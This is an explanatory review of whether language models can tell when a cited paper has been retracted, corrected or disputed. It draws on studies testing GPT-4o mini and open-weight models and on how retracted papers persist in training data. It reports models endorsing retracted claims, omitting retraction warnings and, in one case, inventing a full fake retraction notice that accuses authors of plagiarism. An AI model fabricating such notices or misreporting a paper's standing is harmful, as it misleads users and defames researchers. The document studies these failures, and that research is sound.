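# Can language models reliably report the scholarly standing of a cited source?

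## What scholarly standing is and how a model could know it

Scholarly standing is whether the research community currently treats a published work as sound, corrected, disputed, retracted or superseded. It can change years after publication, and copies that people have already downloaded won't show the change. Many readers now learn about research from AI assistants built on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and generate text in reply. So it matters whether an assistant reports a paper's standing correctly, and whether it mentions a problem without being asked.

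Suppose a student asks an assistant to summarise an article from the *Arabian Journal of Geosciences* about rainfall in mountainous regions and fatigue recovery in athletes. The article is real. It was published in May 2021, and the journal retracted it that November. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a set of recommendations from an American standards body, uses it to show publishers how to label a retracted paper. The assistant might open with the retraction, or it might summarise the article without mentioning it. The second answer would be bad even if the summary were accurate, because the student could then cite the article without knowing it had been retracted.

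### The grades of standing

A correction, also called an erratum or corrigendum, is a notice that fixes a factual error without retracting the paper. *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), calls for only a correction even when a miscalculation runs through a whole article, as long as the direction of the results and conclusions does not change.

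An expression of concern is a journal's notice of serious doubts about an article it has not retracted. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), to which most large publishers belong, issued separate guidance on these notices in 2025. According to *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, an article on Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, COPE wants editors to publish one when the doubts are credible but the evidence does not yet settle what to do, or when an investigation will take months. Some notices lead to a retraction or a correction. In other cases the editor finds nothing to change, or nobody can resolve the question and the notice stays permanently.

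A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published article or count it as part of the record. The article usually stays online, labeled as retracted. In a retraction with replacement, the journal retracts the article and republishes a corrected version. ICMJE reserves this option for honest errors that substantially change the results when the underlying science still appears valid. If a student asks whether such an article was retracted, "yes" is correct for the original, but a student who hears only that won't know to look for the corrected version.

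The journal issues no verdict for the remaining grades. A published critical comment is a letter or article that challenges a particular paper. A failed replication is a new study that repeats an earlier one and does not get the same result. Supersession means that later evidence or a later version has overtaken a work, without any finding of fault. ICMJE states that matters of debate and evolving science "are not errors" and belong in letters or new publications. Journals therefore deliberately attach no notice to a disputed or outdated paper, no matter how many specialists have stopped believing it.

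Journals do not use these words consistently. The Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature* warns that some journals publish what is really a retraction under the heading "erratum" or "withdrawal". Superseded work can also be recorded as retracted. In 2021 Retraction Watch added the reason "Withdrawn (out of date)" to its database, for guidelines and reviews that a journal retracts as a routine part of keeping them current. An assistant that reads only the word "retracted" in such an entry could tell a user that a review was flawed when it was only out of date. Retractions can also be reversed, and the database has a label for reinstatements.

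### Retracted does not mean false

COPE (2020) listed unreliable findings first among its grounds for retraction, whether they result from honest miscalculation or fabrication. It also listed plagiarism, copyright infringement and redundant publication (publishing the same findings twice without saying so). If a journal retracts a plagiarized or duplicate version of a sound study, the finding is as well supported as before, because the original publication still stands. Sometimes the authors did nothing wrong. When Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) matched retractions to highly cited scientists in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, they first removed cases that clearly involved no author error and cases where the journal had republished the paper. They still cautioned that the remaining retractions did not always signify misconduct.

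The opposite mistake is to assume that a paper without a notice is sound. In written testimony to the US Congress in April 2026, Retraction Watch said that retractions "still take too long, and do not happen as often as they should." ICMJE also lets editors decide against correcting a paper more than about ten years old, partly because its authors or data may be unavailable. An old paper with a known error may therefore have no notice about it.

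How often a retraction notice appears depends heavily on the publisher. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026 and found rates ranging from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. Some of this eightyfold gap surely reflects real differences in what the two publishers accepted, but much of it comes from one clean-up around 2023, when Wiley, which had bought Hindawi two years earlier, retracted about 11,000 Hindawi papers. Oppenlaender interprets a publisher's record as reflecting both the misconduct in its journals and its willingness and capacity to act.

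### Who keeps the record

Five places hold most of what anyone can look up:

- The publisher's page for the article should carry the notice, or a link to it.
- PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical research, links articles to their corrections, retractions, expressions of concern, comments and updates.
- Crossref, the organisation with which publishers register articles and their permanent identifiers, holds the notices that publishers report to it.
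- The Retraction Watch database, which Crossref bought in 2023, adds retractions that its staff find for themselves, and Retraction Watch put the total at over 64,000 in spring 2026.
- PubPeer is a website where readers comment on published papers, and it often has the only written trace of a doubt that no journal has acted on.

Crossref's *Retraction Watch*, the documentation for the Retraction Watch database, warns that the database covers corrections and expressions of concern less comprehensively than retractions. Of the 49,268 entries that Oppenlaender drew from the database, 93.5% were retractions, 4.7% expressions of concern and 1.6% corrections. Because coverage is uneven, those shares are a poor measure of how often journals correct papers. Publishers' habits also differ. The ten-publisher set has 467 expressions of concern from SAGE and one from the engineering society IEEE.

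For disputes, PubMed comes closest to an official record. Since 1989, it has linked comments to the articles they discuss, provided the piece was written mainly to comment, according to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*. But a comment may "challenge, refute, support, or expand upon" the original, and the link does not show which, so one has to read the comment to find out. Partly to fill this gap, researchers have built datasets of citation stance, meaning whether a citing passage supports, disputes or merely mentions a work. PubMed has also linked updated articles to their predecessors since 2001, and most of these are reviews from Cochrane, a network that publishes regularly revised summaries of medical evidence.

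A failed replication has no link type of its own, so unless it was framed as a comment, the index lists it as an ordinary paper. There is also no official record when a larger trial or a better method makes an older result obsolete and no one announces it. No database has a field for whether most people in the area still believe a result.

### Memory, the document and retrieval

A model can learn of a paper's standing in three ways, and each has a typical way of failing.

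A model may have learned of a retraction from its training text, the documents it learned from before release, which may include the retraction notice or news coverage of the scandal. But the same text also includes the paper and the works that cite it. In *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, slides for a US National Academies study, Bakker (2025) says that roughly 5% of citations to retracted publications acknowledge the retraction. If that holds for the training text, about nineteen in twenty citing passages treat the paper as an ordinary source, and a model that picks up the majority usage will do the same. Models probably recall retractions best for famous frauds, which journalists and other researchers wrote about at length, and worst for the obscure papers that make up most retractions.

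A model's memory also stops at the end of its training. On 20 November 2026, Retraction Watch reported that *The Lancet* had retracted a case report on codeine and breastfeeding that described an infant's death from opioid poisoning (*Weekend reads*, 2026). A guest post on the site the following week looked back on the report after twenty years. A model whose training ended before November 2026 could have learned that people doubted the report, but not that it had been retracted.

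The second way is to read the standing off the document that the user supplies. NISO says publishers should put "RETRACTED:" before the title, watermark the PDF, and print the date of retraction in a running header. A model that receives such a file can find the retraction in the first line. But a PDF that the student saved in June 2021 has none of these marks and will never be updated. Authors also post copies on preprint servers, university repositories and their own pages, and NISO concedes that a publisher may not always know where those copies are. Expressions of concern are even harder to detect, because publishers do not generally watermark the PDF or change the title for them, so even a newly downloaded copy may not show one.

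The third way is retrieval: software fetches documents or database records at the time of the question and gives them to the model. Of the three, only retrieval can catch last month's retraction of a paper saved last year. It fails when the record is missing or wrong. EASE's *Crossref acquires and opens Retraction Watch data* (2023), an announcement carried by the European Association of Science Editors, reported about 14,000 retractions in Crossref's own records and about 43,000 in Retraction Watch's. An assistant that consulted only Crossref's records would have found at most a third as many. Records can also wrongly show a retraction. In a November 2025 thread on Crossref's user forum, a user asked whether 18 Elsevier articles had been marked as retracted by mistake. A March 2026 thread concerns an article whose database record and web page conflicted on whether the publisher had withdrawn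 it. Products differ in how they supply such records to an assistant, and an assistant that can search may still answer from memory.

Not every model has all three. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, often work without web access, so they have only their memory and whatever the user pastes in.

### Four things a test can measure

"Does the model know about retractions?" covers at least four tasks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

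Answering a direct question is the simplest task. The student names the paper and asks whether the journal has retracted it or whether other researchers dispute it. Mentioning these possibilities helps a model that partly remembers the paper's standing, but may also make it more likely to agree.

An unprompted warning is harder to give than an answer to a direct question and, for most users, more useful. The student asked only for a summary, and someone who already suspected the paper could have checked for a retraction without help. A model that gives no warning may lack the information, or it may have it and not bring it up. Telling these apart requires also asking the same model directly about the same paper. The first problem calls for better records, and the second for different behaviour.

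A paper's standing also depends on why the journal retracted it. Telling a student that a journal retracted a paper for fraud, when its authors had reported their own honest mistake, is a serious error about real people. The error is easy to make because PubMed does not separate honest error from misconduct or plagiarism, so a model that relies on PubMed's label can only guess the reason or leave it out. The Retraction Watch database is more specific, with 111 reason codes, several of which can apply to one paper. Retraction notices often give little detail. NISO points out that a publisher may need an institution's consent before making a finding of misconduct public, and COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that notices sometimes give no information beyond the retraction itself. In such cases, a model should report that the journal gave no reason.

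The last task is describing a dispute fairly. A dispute has an original claim, one or more objections, and often an authors' reply, which PubMed links to both the critical letter and the criticized article. A fair account gives each side's actual argument and some sense of how much weight it carries among specialists. An assistant can fail by leaving out the critics or the reply, or by giving a lone objector and a large body of contrary evidence equal weight. A tester can use the date and notice of a retraction to mark an answer right or wrong, but has to know the field to grade an account of a dispute.

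### Misses and false alarms

For the tasks that have a right answer, two kinds of error matter. A miss is a retracted or discredited work that the model treats as sound. A false alarm is a sound work that the model calls retracted or discredited. Neither count means much alone, as an invented example shows. Take 1,000 papers, of which journals have retracted 10, and three imaginary models:

| Model's behaviour | Misses (of 10 retracted) | False alarms (of 990 sound) | Correct answers (of 1,000) |
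|---|---|---|---|
| Calls every paper sound | 10 | 0 | 990 |
| Calls every paper retracted | 0 | 990 | 10 |
| Catches most retractions, with some errors | 2 | 99 | 899 |

A model that never warns anyone is right 99% of the time, and one that warns about every paper never misses a paper that deserves a warning. The third model is the only one that can tell the papers apart at all, but it has the middling score. Even its warnings deserve suspicion, since only 8 of the 107 are right.

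That last problem arises because retractions are rare, and real rates make it sharper. Suppose a checker catches every retracted paper but also flags 1% of sound ones. Run over 10,000 Elsevier papers at Oppenlaender's rate, it would flag about 4 retracted papers and about 100 sound ones. Over 10,000 Hindawi papers, it would flag 320 retracted papers and about 97 sound ones. The checker is therefore close to useless for Elsevier but rather good for Hindawi. People probably ask about a paper more often when they already doubt it, which would make the checker's warnings right more often. An assistant that checks every reference a student mentions, without being asked, would not have this advantage.

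## Tests without web access: ChatGPT and three open-weight models on famous retracted articles

Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, has led two studies of what models can report about a paper's standing from memory alone. The earlier study tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would give warnings unprompted. The later one put a direct question to three open-weight models. The models did badly in both studies, even though the articles had drawn a lot of attention online, which gave the models about as good a chance of having read about their problems as they are likely to get.

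### Quality grades for 217 articles

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, started from the Retraction Watch database and added the articles that Scopus, a large index of research, marks as retracted. That gave them 56,705 articles. They ranked these by mentions in the mainstream media and Wikipedia, then by mentions on social media, using counts from the tracking company Altmetric.com. They took the top 250 and dropped those whose abstracts were no longer online. In August 2024 they looked up the standing of the 219 that remained:

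| Standing in August 2024 | Articles |
|---|---|
| Retraction notice | 144 |
| Retracted and replaced or republished | 26 |
| Expression of concern | 16 |
| Corrected or updated | 12 |
| No notice from the publisher, but concerns elsewhere, such as on PubPeer | 11 |
| Withdrawn | 9 |
| Retracted, then reinstated | 1 |

Two more dropped out later because their "abstracts" turned out to be retraction notices. So not all of the final 217 were retracted, although Horizons' *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted* described them that way. A corrected article may deserve a good grade, but for nearly every article on the list, there was something about its standing that a careful assistant would have mentioned.

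In September 2024 the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the title and abstract of each article and asked it to grade the research on the scale used by the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. The top grades are 3* (internationally excellent) and 4* (world leading). Because the model's grade varies between runs, they asked 30 times per article and averaged the results. They did not ask about retraction "because that's not what a user would do", Thelwall told Khedkar (*ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*).

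This produced 6,510 reports. Thelwall and colleagues searched them for words such as "retract", "correct", "error" and "violation", and read every match. No report mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. A few mentioned errors, but never the one in the notice. One report, for example, raised a concern about measurement error in waist circumference. The average grade was between 3* and 4* for 73% of the articles.

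The researchers also checked whether the model might have known about the retractions and lowered the articles' grades without saying so. There is little sign of this, though they acknowledge that they can't rule out some influence. Twenty-seven articles averaged below 2.5*, where the distribution of grades has a visible break. In its reports on these articles, the model mostly criticised general weakness or a lack of novelty, or objected that the article was only a review. It described the topic as controversial in five cases. The better-known cases did not get lower grades either. The correlation between an article's grade and its rank for online attention was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero.

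The two articles submitted by mistake, with retraction notices in place of their abstracts, averaged 1.01* and 1.13*. A retraction notice contains no research to grade, and any text without research would probably have scored as badly, so these scores are not good evidence that the model lowers its score because of a retraction when given the notice.

The timing of the retractions explains very little. The model's training text ended on 1 October 2023. The retraction, correction or first critical comment came after that date for only 14 of the 217 articles, and six of those had been criticised earlier. That leaves eight articles, or 4%, whose problems became public too late to be in the training text.

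The grading test can't show why the model gave no warning. A model given a grading scheme may follow it and leave out things it could have reported if asked. In the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, Thelwall therefore went further than the evidence when he spoke of "the inability of ChatGPT to identify retracted research".

### Sixty-one claims from retracted articles

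The same study also tested whether GPT-4o mini would repeat the findings of retracted articles. Thelwall read the abstracts and retraction notices and wrote down one main claim per article. He used only formally retracted articles and left out those retracted solely for duplication or ethical violations, since their findings might be fine. He also left out findings that were inconclusive or too complicated to state simply. This left 61 claims, including "Green coffee extract reduces obesity" and the claim that lawns left unmown in May have more pollinators.

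The researchers asked the model ten times whether each claim was true. Thelwall and an outside coder sorted the 610 answers independently, with moderate agreement, and Thelwall settled the differences.

| Answer about the claim | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True, or likely to be true | 267 | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 79 | 13.0% |
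| Controversial | 29 | 4.8% |
| Uncertain, or in need of more evidence | 38 | 6.2% |
| Not established as true | 89 | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 43 | 7.0% |
| False | 7 | 1.1% |

The top three rows, the favourable answers, add up to about two-thirds. The model answered "true" all ten times for 12 of the 61 claims and "false" all ten times for none. For five claims, some answers said the claim was true and others said it was unproven or untrue, so which answer a user got depended on chance.

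A retracted claim can still be true, and most of these are hard for an outsider to check. An exception is the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, which rests on a single fossil that researchers now accept is a forgery. The article was retracted in 2012, more than a decade before the model's training text ended, but the model still affirmed the claim. This is a clear error, though it is unlikely to harm many people.

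The model's answers were more cautious where the stakes were higher. Five claims received doubtful or negative answers all ten times. Three were about COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination), one was about hearing aids and dementia, and one was about proteins on white blood cells. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model was either trained on a lot of text about COVID-19 or given special safeguards for it. In either case, the caution was a response to the subject, and nothing in the answers suggests that the model had information about the retraction of these particular papers.

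The claims test had no comparison group of similar claims from sound papers, so we don't know whether an endorsement rate of two-thirds is lower than usual. If GPT-4o mini endorses 95% of sound claims, it had learned much of the doubt about the claims tested here, but if it endorses only two-thirds of sound claims too, it had learned none of it.

### Asking outright

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) put the direct question to three open-weight models: GPT OSS 120B from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B from Google and DeepSeek R1 70B. (The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters.) He used the 161 articles from the earlier set that journals had retracted before October 2023, and the models' training text ran to mid-2024 or later. He did not test GPT-4o mini, so the results can't settle why that model did not mention the retractions,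 but they do show whether broadly similar models have this information at all.

The model was prompted to act as a researcher concerned with retractions and to say whether the article had been retracted, yes or no, "from its title and abstract". It also had to give the reason and then a copy of the retraction notice.

| Model | Recognised as retracted (of 161) | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 132 |
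| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 136 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 142 |

Even the correct answers were often wrong in their details. When a model named the journal, it was often the wrong one. The volume number was almost always wrong, and the reason for the retraction was usually vague and at least partly incorrect. For a retracted article on near-ambient superconductivity, Gemma 3 gave the reasons as doubts about reproducibility and "issues with data fabrication". According to the official notice, the article misdescribed where its materials came from and how the researchers had measured and processed their data, and others had questioned the electrical resistance readings. The passages Thelwall quotes from the notice do not allege fabrication.

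### The models miss the same articles

The three models each catch about 15% of retractions, and asking all three barely helps because their answers overlap so much. All three recognised the same 14 articles, compared with about 0.5 expected by chance, and all three missed the same 125, compared with 98 expected by chance. Thelwall tested this pattern statistically and found very strong evidence that the answers were not independent.

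Asking a second or third model adds little. GPT OSS 120B, the best of the three, caught 29 of the 161 articles (18%). Of the 132 it missed, Gemma caught three and DeepSeek another four, bringing the total to 36 (22%). If the models' errors had been independent, the three together would have caught about 63.

Thelwall attributes the agreement to overlapping training text, which is probably the main reason, since all three models will have been trained on text about the same famous cases. However, models could also agree because they make the same guess. An abstract announcing superconductivity near room temperature looks like it comes from the kind of paper that journals retract, so a model could answer "yes" without remembering anything about the case. The models' reasons were often wrong, which fits this explanation rather well. The study didn't include sound articles with equally startling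 abstracts, which would be needed to tell memory from guessing.

### False alarms on ordinary articles

It did include a large benchmark of ordinary articles. Thelwall chose eight journals in different fields from the open-access publisher MDPI, among them *Humanities*, *Molecules* and *Healthcare*. He asked the three models about each of 34,070 non-retracted articles, once with the title and abstract alone and once with the full text. False alarms were rare. The models produced 28 from titles and abstracts, against 48,803 correct answers, and 55 from full texts, of which 40 came from GPT OSS, 15 from Gemma and none from DeepSeek.

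Those counts leave out many queries. Testing three models on the titles and abstracts of 34,070 articles could have produced 102,210 answers, but fewer than half appear in the results. With the full texts, tens of thousands of queries also produced no answer or an answer in a format that Thelwall's method could not use. The false-alarm rate therefore covers only usable answers, and the missing ones could differ from them.

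Some of the false alarms were elaborate. For one article from *Fractal and Fractional*, a model invented an entire retraction notice, supposedly from an editor-in-chief. The notice named the wrong journal, alleged verbatim copying from three earlier papers and inconsistent mathematics, and cited COPE's guidelines. The prompt may have encouraged this, since a model that answers "yes" must then fill a space marked for the notice. But a real user who gets a "yes" would also ask for the notice.

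The benchmark also accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full texts, the models got eight of nine answers right. The one error was DeepSeek's reply that nothing in the title or abstract indicated a retraction. Three articles are too few for a precise measurement, but the contrast with the 12% to 18% in the main test is large. These models can usually recognize a retraction that is labeled, but they rarely report it from memory when the label has been removed.

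Perhaps the false alarms came from models detecting real flaws in an article and inferring that a journal must have retracted it. To check, Thelwall gave the models the full texts again and asked whether each article contained any clear errors in its research methods. He instructed them not to mention errors they were unsure about. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in 97% to 100% of articles, depending on the journal. GPT OSS ranged from 58% in *Humanities* to 95% in *Sustainability*, and DeepSeek from 58% to 86%. Thelwall then examined a selection of the reported errors, covering 30 articles. Some of the reports were wrong, and others concerned trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. He found two plausible cases, both too complex for him to be sure about.

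The false alarms must have some cause other than the models' belief that an article had clear errors. If models called every such article retracted, there would have been tens of thousands of false alarms instead of a few dozen. A model's opinion of an article's methods is also no substitute for a retraction record. In the earlier study, GPT-4o mini gave high grades to most of a collection of retracted and disputed articles. The two studies used different models and prompts, but in both the verdict seems to have depended more on the question than on the article.

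### How much an answer should change one's mind

What should a user believe after one of these models answers "not retracted"? That depends, as before, on how rare retractions are.

Given titles and abstracts, the three models together recognised retractions in 73 of 483 chances (15%) and gave 28 false alarms in 48,831 usable answers (0.057%). Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025) found in *Mapping Academic Integrity* that 0.12% of papers across all fields from 2000 to 2024 had been retracted, and 0.43% of those published in 2022. We can assume 0.2%, a round number in between.

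Now imagine 100,000 papers, of which journals have retracted 200. The model calls 30 of the 200 retracted and misses 170. Of the 99,800 sound papers it wrongly calls about 57 retracted. Therefore:

- It gives 87 warnings and 30 are right, so "retracted" is correct about 35% of the time.
- It answers "not retracted" for about 99,913 papers and is wrong about 170 of them. The chance that such a paper is retracted is 0.17%, compared with 0.20% before anyone asked.

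The second result matters more, since nearly every answer is "not retracted". That answer is correct 99.8% of the time but gives the user almost no information, because it multiplies the odds of a retraction by only about 0.85. An answer of "retracted" multiplies them by about 260.

The table repeats the calculation for several fields, using the rates that Zhou and colleagues report and the unrealistic assumption that the models perform equally well in each field.

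| Field | Share retracted | Chance of retraction after "not retracted" | Chance of retraction after "retracted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.035% | 0.030% | 8% |
| All fields | 0.12% | 0.10% | 24% |
| The example above | 0.20% | 0.17% | 35% |
| Computer science | 0.34% | 0.29% | 47% |
| Human-computer interaction | 8.99% | 7.7% | 96% |

Thelwall concludes that when models wrongly claim a retraction "it seems safe to ignore the claims", because the claims don't come from errors found in the paper and so aren't evidence against it. That holds for a reader who already knows the paper is sound, but a user who asks a model doesn't know this. For that user, a "yes" raises the chance of a retraction from one in 500 to about one in three. That is far too low to justify dropping the paper or telling anyone else that it has been retracted, but high enough to justify a quick check of the publisher's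 page.

These figures probably overstate how well the models do. Thelwall deliberately chose famous cases and calls the test a best-case scenario. Most retracted papers are obscure, and if the models caught only 5% of those, an answer of "retracted" would be right about 15% of the time in the main example. The false-alarm rate may also be too low, since it comes from ordinary articles in MDPI journals, and sound papers on notorious subjects could well attract more false alarms.

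### Would a fairer test have found more?

Neither study gave the models an article's authors, journal, date or permanent identifier. This made retractions harder to recognise, because news stories about a scandal tend to name the scientist and often omit the paper's title. A model could have learned the story and still fail to connect it with an abstract. Thelwall and colleagues defend their choice because ChatGPT's grades match those of experts better when it sees only the title and abstract. That is a good reason for grading that way, but it doesn't apply to recognising retractions. In the later study, Thelwall partly concedes the point by suggesting that models may store what they learned about a retraction in a way that titles and abstracts don't often bring up. The 15% is therefore a fair estimate for a user who pastes in an abstract, but possibly too low for one who asks about a well-known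 fraud by name.

The direct question is open to a similar complaint, because it told the models to answer from the title and abstract. Many seem to have taken this literally, since the explanation for a "no" was often that the supplied text did not indicate a retraction. Thelwall takes this as a sign that the models only scanned the text without drawing on other knowledge, and he accepts that other prompts might have given other results. It will remain unclear how much of the failure is due to missing knowledge until someone retests the 161 articles with a question such as "What do you remember about this paper?"

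The format also didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. A model with no memory of an article had to guess, and "no" was the sensible guess because journals retract so few papers. When models are free to admit ignorance, they differ enormously in how readily they do so. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested many models on obscure factual questions. It reports that when GPT-4.1 and its mini version failed to answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer instead of declining 98% to 99% of the time, compared with only 3% to 4% for the nano and mini versions of GPT-5. A model like these GPT-5 versions might say "I don't know" about many of the retractions that the tested models missed, which would be a big improvement for users even if it recognised no more retractions.

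The three open-weight models, which Thelwall calls "major contemporary LLMs", are all modest by the standards of late 2026, and two were modest when they came out. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls its models lightweight. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 is a compact model built on Meta's Llama, as *Enhancing Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explains, and not the full R1. GPT-4o mini, used in the earlier study, recalled fewer facts than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (55.4% against 62.2%).

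According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model answered 16.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly without browsing, and 78.2% incorrectly. OpenAI notes that smaller models know less about the world and invent more. The two tests aren't equally hard, but the comparison makes GPT OSS's 18% detection rate look like ordinary poor recall rather than a specific problem with retractions. If so, larger models should do better, at least on famous cases, although among these three Gemma beat a DeepSeek model more than twice as large. Thelwall agreed, when he spoke to Khedkar, that someone should repeat the earlier study with more powerful models.

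Thelwall accounts for the lack of web search by limiting his conclusion to models running locally, and he says that web versions can look a retraction up. He also qualified the earlier ChatGPT result, telling Retraction Watch that ChatGPT did not seem designed to be careful about retracted information "at the time that we tested it" (*AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*). The results are still relevant because plenty of people run models offline, and access to search doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, a 2026 test of nine free tools, the best handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly.

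In June 2025, Thelwall and colleagues found no mention of retractions in OpenAI's help pages. They asked the company's support bot, which replied that ChatGPT "won't independently alert you or filter out retracted research". A chatbot's account of how a product works is weak evidence, but this one fits their findings.

Horizons reports that Debora Weber-Wulff, a computer scientist at HTW Berlin, was not convinced by the method of the 2025 study. She pointed out that people also struggle to find out whether a paper has been retracted, because journals and universities are reluctant to mark it properly. Thelwall and colleagues, by contrast, say that publishers' pages now typically carry clear notices, so they thought it unlikely that the model's training had never included the information. They are probably right about the publishers' pages for famous articles, but those notices may not reach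 the training text. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked retracted papers in one public collection of research papers for training models and found that, for 79% of them, the collection did not mention the retraction.

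## Retracted papers in training text: a count in one public dataset and a test of labels

A retracted paper's claims appear in a model's training text in the paper itself and in the articles, web pages and encyclopedia entries that repeat them, but little of that text mentions the retraction. This probably explains much of the poor recall in Thelwall's test of famous retractions.

Repetition has a large effect on what a model remembers. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model answers a factual question more accurately when more of its training documents relate to the question, and that the relationship is causal. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) found the same pattern in small models whose training text is entirely public. Accuracy more than doubled when the answer appeared in over 50 training documents instead of five or fewer, except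 in the very smallest models, which remembered almost nothing.

The effect also holds for papers. For *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to recommend 100 computer science papers and checked every reference by hand. Seventeen of the papers did not exist. For the rest, references were more accurate the more citations a paper had, and beyond about 1,200 citations the model reproduced them almost word for word. It hardly learned publication years at all, though nearly every citation gives the year. Retractions should be even harder to learn, because few citations mention them.

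Language models sometimes learn rare facts. In *LMEnt* (2025), a one-billion-parameter model learned roughly 8% of the facts that appeared only one to ten times in a stretch of training. A model might therefore learn of a retraction from a single notice in its training text, but it can't be relied on to do so.

### Citations that leave out the retraction

The imbalance starts with human authors, who rarely mention that a paper they cite has been retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, took 7,813 retracted papers from PubMed and collected 48,134 passages (sentences or table cells) that cite them in open-access biomedical articles. They searched the 13,252 passages published after the year of the retraction for words such as "retract" and read each match. Only 722 of the 13,252 passages (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

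Even 5.4% overstates what a model would find, because it leaves out the citations from before the retraction. Those are the majority, and they are all still in the literature. Measured against all 48,134 passages, the 722 acknowledgments come to 1.5%, or about one in 67. (The true share is probably a little higher, since Hsiao and Schneider did not check the 6,412 passages from the year of the retraction itself.)

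They also counted generously. If an article acknowledged the retraction anywhere, they counted every passage in it that cited the paper as acknowledging the retraction. The citing sentence itself mentioned the retraction in only 169 passages. In another 159, the only sign was a citation of the retraction notice, which a model would miss if the dataset's builders had removed the reference lists.

Citations of notorious retracted papers are more likely to acknowledge the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider list earlier studies of individual cases, including one of Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism. In that study, 72% of citations to the paper between 2011 and 2018 acknowledged the retraction. For two retracted COVID-19 papers, the figure was 47.5%.

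At the other extreme, the median retracted paper in PubMed had only seven citations, two of them from after the retraction. A model may have learned about neither the paper nor its retraction. Papers in between are probably the most likely to mislead a model, because they are cited often enough for it to learn their claims but their retractions drew too little attention for it to learn about those too.

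A clinical trial reported in 2005 that omega-3 fatty acids reduced inflammation in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but the journal retracted it in 2008 because the data were falsified. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds*, Jodi Schneider's team could examine the wording of 112 later citations, and 96% of them did not mention the retraction. Over 41% of those described the trial in detail. Citations rose after the retraction, which is unusual. Schneider thinks one reason is that this was the first supposed randomised trial on its question, so authors had little else to cite.

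The false result also spread indirectly. Schneider's team looked at papers that cited those detailed descriptions. Hsiao and Schneider report that 23 of these papers relied on information from the trial without citing it, so a search for the trial's title would find none of them.

Journals' notices may do little to slow citation of problematic papers. The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers* describes a comparison of 172 trial reports by one nutrition researcher, of which 23 had been retracted, 79 had some other notice and 70 had none. Citations rose and fell at much the same pace in all three groups. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when the trials were already well established in the literature. Schneider, who was not involved, doubts that results for one author apply generally.

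### Retracted papers on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is a common source of training text, and its editors can change an article at any time. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia. In 336 cases (28.4%), the article mentioned the retraction from the start. Editors added another 608 citations before the paper was retracted and 237 afterward without any warning in the text.

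That left 845 citations that needed correction. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of them and added a warning to 103, while 278 (32.9%) were still uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counted from when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page. It was about five years in the health sciences and over seven in the life sciences, compared with 228 days in the physical sciences. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers with more academic citations, and a model is also most likely to have memorized the claims in those papers.

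Removing a citation protects readers of the page, but only the added warnings can help a model trained on the new version learn about the retraction. A developer who copied Wikipedia before the page was edited still has the old text.

Even so, Wikipedia does much better than the journals. If the 336 good citations were all still in place, 439 of the 717 remaining citations, or 61%, came with a mention of the retraction. Shi and colleagues also used a strict standard that excluded warnings found only in the reference list, where a program called RetractionBot puts them. A model trained on complete pages could learn from those warnings too.

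### Counting retracted papers in peS2o

Developers rarely publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI has published peS2o, a collection of academic papers it prepared for training language models. Soldaini and Lo (2023) report in *peS2o (Pretraining Efficiently on S2ORC) Dataset* that the second version has about 39 million documents and runs to early January 2023. Around 8 million of the documents are full papers, and the rest are titles with abstracts.

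*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Sébastien Gracia, October 2026) estimates how many documents in peS2o are retracted papers. Gracia, a co-founder of the French company Loxyn, took 38,422 papers from the Retraction Watch database that journals had retracted before December 2022 and that had unique titles of at least 30 characters. He then searched peS2o for the same titles and years and found 12,651 matches.

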